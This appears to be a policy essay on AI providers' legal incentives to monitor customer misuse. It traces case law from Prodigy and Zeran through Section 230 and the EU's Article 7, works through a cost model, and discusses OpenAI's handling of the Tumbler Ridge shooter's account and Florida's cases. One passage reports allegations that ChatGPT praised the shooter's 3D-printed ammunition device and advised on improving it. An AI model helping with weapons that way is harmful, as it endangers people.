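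Its competitor Prodigy wanted to be a service for families. It published rules for users, ran software that screened messages for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In October 1994 an unidentified user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, and so could be liable even for a post it hadn't known about. He reasoned that Prodigy had chosen to control what appeared on its boards and had advertised the fact. Users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far more than its staff could read. (The firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud, so the user may have had a point.)

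A lawyer advising an online service in 1995 would therefore have had good reason to recommend screening nothing.

### Section 230 and Article 7

Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to overrule the Prodigy decision. It has a provision on publishers and another that protects services when they restrict objectionable material in good faith. The second helps a provider when a banned customer sues over the ban, but not when a victim says the provider spotted a danger and left the account open. To defend against the victim's suit, the provider would need the publisher provision, which may not cover text that a model writes.

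The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the publisher provision very broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Someone had posted fake advertisements that listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained repeatedly and said AOL was too slow to remove the posts. The court held that AOL wasn't liable, even after his complaints. One reason was that if knowledge created liability, a service would increase its own liability by investigating its users' posts.

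Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online services that voluntarily look for users' illegal content keep their protection from liability for it, provided they look diligently and in good faith. But a hosting service that finds something illegal and doesn't act promptly loses its protection for that item. The act probably doesn't cover plain API requests.

### What monitoring costs the provider

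A made-up example shows how much these rules matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will misuse a business customer's account this year and cause serious harm. Monitoring the account costs $20,000 and catches 80% of such misuse. The provider fails to act on 10% of what it catches, perhaps because an analyst misreads an alert or a manager doesn't want to lose the customer. If the provider detects the misuse and doesn't stop it, it pays the victims $10 million.

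Under a rule that makes providers pay only for harm they knew about, a provider that doesn't monitor expects to pay nothing. A provider that monitors pays $20,000 for the system and expects to pay $8,000 in liability (1% × 80% × 10% × $10 million), for a total of $28,000. A provider that cares only about its own costs therefore won't monitor. If the harm itself also amounts to $10 million, that choice is bad for everyone else, because monitoring would have prevented $72,000 of expected harm for $20,000.

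Now suppose that victims can also recover for harm the provider didn't see. They collect an average of $5 million if it never looked, because they win about half the time. If it looked and missed the misuse, they collect an average of $1 million, because juries usually accept that it took reasonable care. A provider that doesn't monitor now expects to pay $50,000. One that monitors expects to pay $30,000, which is the same $28,000 as before plus $2,000 for misuse it misses (1% × 20% × $1 million). Monitoring is now cheaper, and would remain so as long as the average payment for unmonitored harm was above $3 million.

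The table shows how different rules change the payments.

| Rule | Payment if nobody looked | Payment if the provider looked but missed it | Payment if it detected the misuse and didn't stop it | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stratton Oakmont* | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $48,000 |
| Actual knowledge, roughly the EU's rule for hosting | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $0 | $28,000 |
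| Section 230, where it applies | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Negligence | $5 million | $1 million | $10 million | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Willful blindness could raise what a provider pays for harm it didn't see from nothing to $10 million, but usually only if the provider had been warned about that particular customer. Zero data retention lowers the detection rate, because a provider that keeps no text will miss some patterns. The model also leaves out reputation. Social media companies spend heavily on moderation despite Section 230's legal protection, because users and advertisers want it.

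The negligence rule looks best here, but it gives the provider no financial reason to choose a system that catches more misuse. Suppose a worse system also costs $20,000 but catches only 40% of misuse. The provider expects to pay $4,000 for misuse it detects but doesn't stop and $6,000 for misuse it misses, so its total is still $30,000, although the system prevents only half as much harm. The total stays the same because a detected case has a 10% chance of costing $10 million, which averages $1 million, the same as a missed case. A provider that failed to act on more than 10% of the misuse it detected would save money by detecting less. With the better system, if it failed to act on more than 35%, not monitoring at all would be cheaper.

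### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

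The two sides disagree about why OpenAI didn't call the police. According to O'Leary, the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's rules then required. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police and decided not to.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The complaints say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. It makes this claim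 "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

In her letter, written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary said that OpenAI had brought in experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria for contacting the police, so that work had apparently begun before the attack. Users no longer have to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to report them, and she said it would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. If OpenAI had rechecked its old bans under the new criteria, it might have reported the shooter in time. O'Leary doesn't mention such a recheck.

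*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister soon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI could do this only for messages it had kept, and each one it reread would add to what it could be held responsible for.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, alleging that it had failed to notify the police and had aided the shooting. Thirty people who were at the school filed suits on September 2. British Columbia sued on September 21, adding the allegation that OpenAI's leaders had rejected a staff recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits so that British Columbia's courts can hear them, because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks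 U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the shooter's conversations. She did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on December 8, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued that a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications supported sealing, but she found it hadn't shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

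### Florida's two cases against OpenAI

Florida is pursuing OpenAI in a civil suit and a criminal investigation. The criminal investigation concerns the April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Attorney General James Uthmeier was already looking into the company when he widened the inquiry to possible crimes, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). Bond described the criminal investigation as still under way in early September.

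Uthmeier filed the civil suit against OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers. On September 28 he asked the judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). He also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes (News Service of Florida, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). This may mean he doubts existing law is enough to convict OpenAI.

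OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. As far as is publicly known, nobody at the company had reviewed the gunman's conversations before the attack.

### Would OpenAI have been safer if it hadn't looked?

The June 2025 review weakened OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI can't say it had no idea the shooter might be dangerous, and the plaintiffs can ask every employee who took part in the review what they thought and who overruled them.

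But not looking wouldn't have kept OpenAI out of court. Judge Corley called ChatGPT's answers to the shooter "a central issue", and the plaintiffs could have sued over those answers even if no employee had seen them. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. In the Florida State case, OpenAI faces a private suit and a criminal investigation even though it isn't known to have had any warning. For consumer chatbots, the model's $0 for unseen harm therefore looks too low, although no court has yet decided the right figure.

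The model also simplifies by assuming that a provider either acts on an alert and stops the harm or does nothing. OpenAI acted, but its ban protected its own service more than it protected the people of Tumbler Ridge. If bans often fail like this, the 10% failure rate is too low as well, and monitoring is less worthwhile for the provider.

Both shootings involve consumer accounts, which ZDR doesn't cover. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a business customer's app with ZDR, the provider would probably have had no conversation for its employees to argue about and no logs for a judge to release. The victims' best argument would probably be that the provider should have alerted the customer.

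### A duty of reasonable care

One remedy is to require providers to take reasonable care to detect and stop serious misuse. Ordinary negligence law may already require this, but victims first have to persuade a court that the provider owed them a duty. A statute could establish that duty. Two weeks after the attack, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged Canada's government to include chatbots in a new version of a 2024 bill. That bill would have required social media services to take adequate measures against harmful content.

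In the model, this is the only remedy under which not knowing about misuse costs a provider money. But nobody knows in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, and after a shooting almost any missed warning looks obvious. Providers might respond by reading far more than they need to, which would intrude on honest customers' privacy. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing minimum standards, for instance that real-time classifiers and a system like PSP are enough for a hospital. It would also have to test how much these systems catch, or providers could satisfy the duty with the 40% system.

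### A defined duty to report

The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for a narrower rule, with Canada-wide standards and "clear reporting thresholds" for credible risks. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. OpenAI's policy has become firmer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may" refer imminent threats to the police, while its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says it notifies them. But OpenAI can change that policy whenever it likes, whereas a law would bind both OpenAI and its competitors.

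A clear rule should reduce the number of alerts that providers mishandle. If it cut the failure rate in the model from 10% to 2%, monitoring would cost $21,600 instead of $28,000 under the actual knowledge rule, but not monitoring would still cost nothing. A duty to report only what a provider knows, like the American duty on CSAM, therefore can't by itself remove the incentive not to monitor.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) opposes a broad duty to report. He argues that it would encourage companies to watch users more closely, that low thresholds could expose innocent people to police investigations, and that the same logic would extend to email and cloud storage. He would start by making companies publish their standards and the number of reports they make.

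The reporting threshold strongly affects how many attackers a provider identifies and how many other users it reports. Suppose that a provider flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content and that ten of those users will attack someone. A strict threshold might produce 500 reports that include four of the attackers, while a looser one might produce 10,000 reports that include seven. The looser threshold would identify three more attackers but add 9,500 reports, nearly all about people who were never going to hurt anyone. These numbers are invented, but the statistics Geist wants would help lawmakers estimate the real ones.

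American banks already have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, and federal law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. The Treasury received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023. Critics have long complained that banks file many of them mainly to protect themselves, which makes the useful ones harder to find. AI providers would probably do the same if the law punished them for every missed threat but not for unnecessary reports.

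### A safe harbor for good-faith monitoring

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A very broad safe harbor would protect any provider that monitors in good faith, whatever it then does about the results. In the model, this removes the $8,000 penalty for knowledge, but monitoring still costs $20,000, so a provider that owes nothing for unseen harm still won't monitor. The rule would also protect a manager who reads a warning and ignores it.

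American law already has some narrower protections. Providers are largely immune from suits over their CSAM reports unless they act maliciously or recklessly. Under a federal rule of evidence, plaintiffs also generally can't use safety improvements made after an injury to prove that a company had been negligent. That rule may not help OpenAI much with its new criteria for contacting the police if the company adopted them before the attack.

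A safe harbor would work better alongside a duty of reasonable care. If it covered misuse that the provider missed, the provider would have a reason to buy the weakest system that qualified. A better version would cover honest mistakes about misuse that the provider detected, as long as trained reviewers had followed a published procedure and recorded their reasons. Suppose half of the provider's failures to act are mistakes of this kind. Under the negligence rule, the system that catches 80% would then cost $26,000 and the one that catches 40% would cost $28,000, so better detection would finally be cheaper for the provider. However, some victims of honest mistakes would get nothing from the provider.

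Under such a rule, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would probably lose the part of their case about OpenAI's failure to call the police if trained reviewers applied the company's standard and misjudged the danger, as in O'Leary's account. The safe harbor wouldn't protect OpenAI if public relations staff overruled those reviewers, as the complaints allege.
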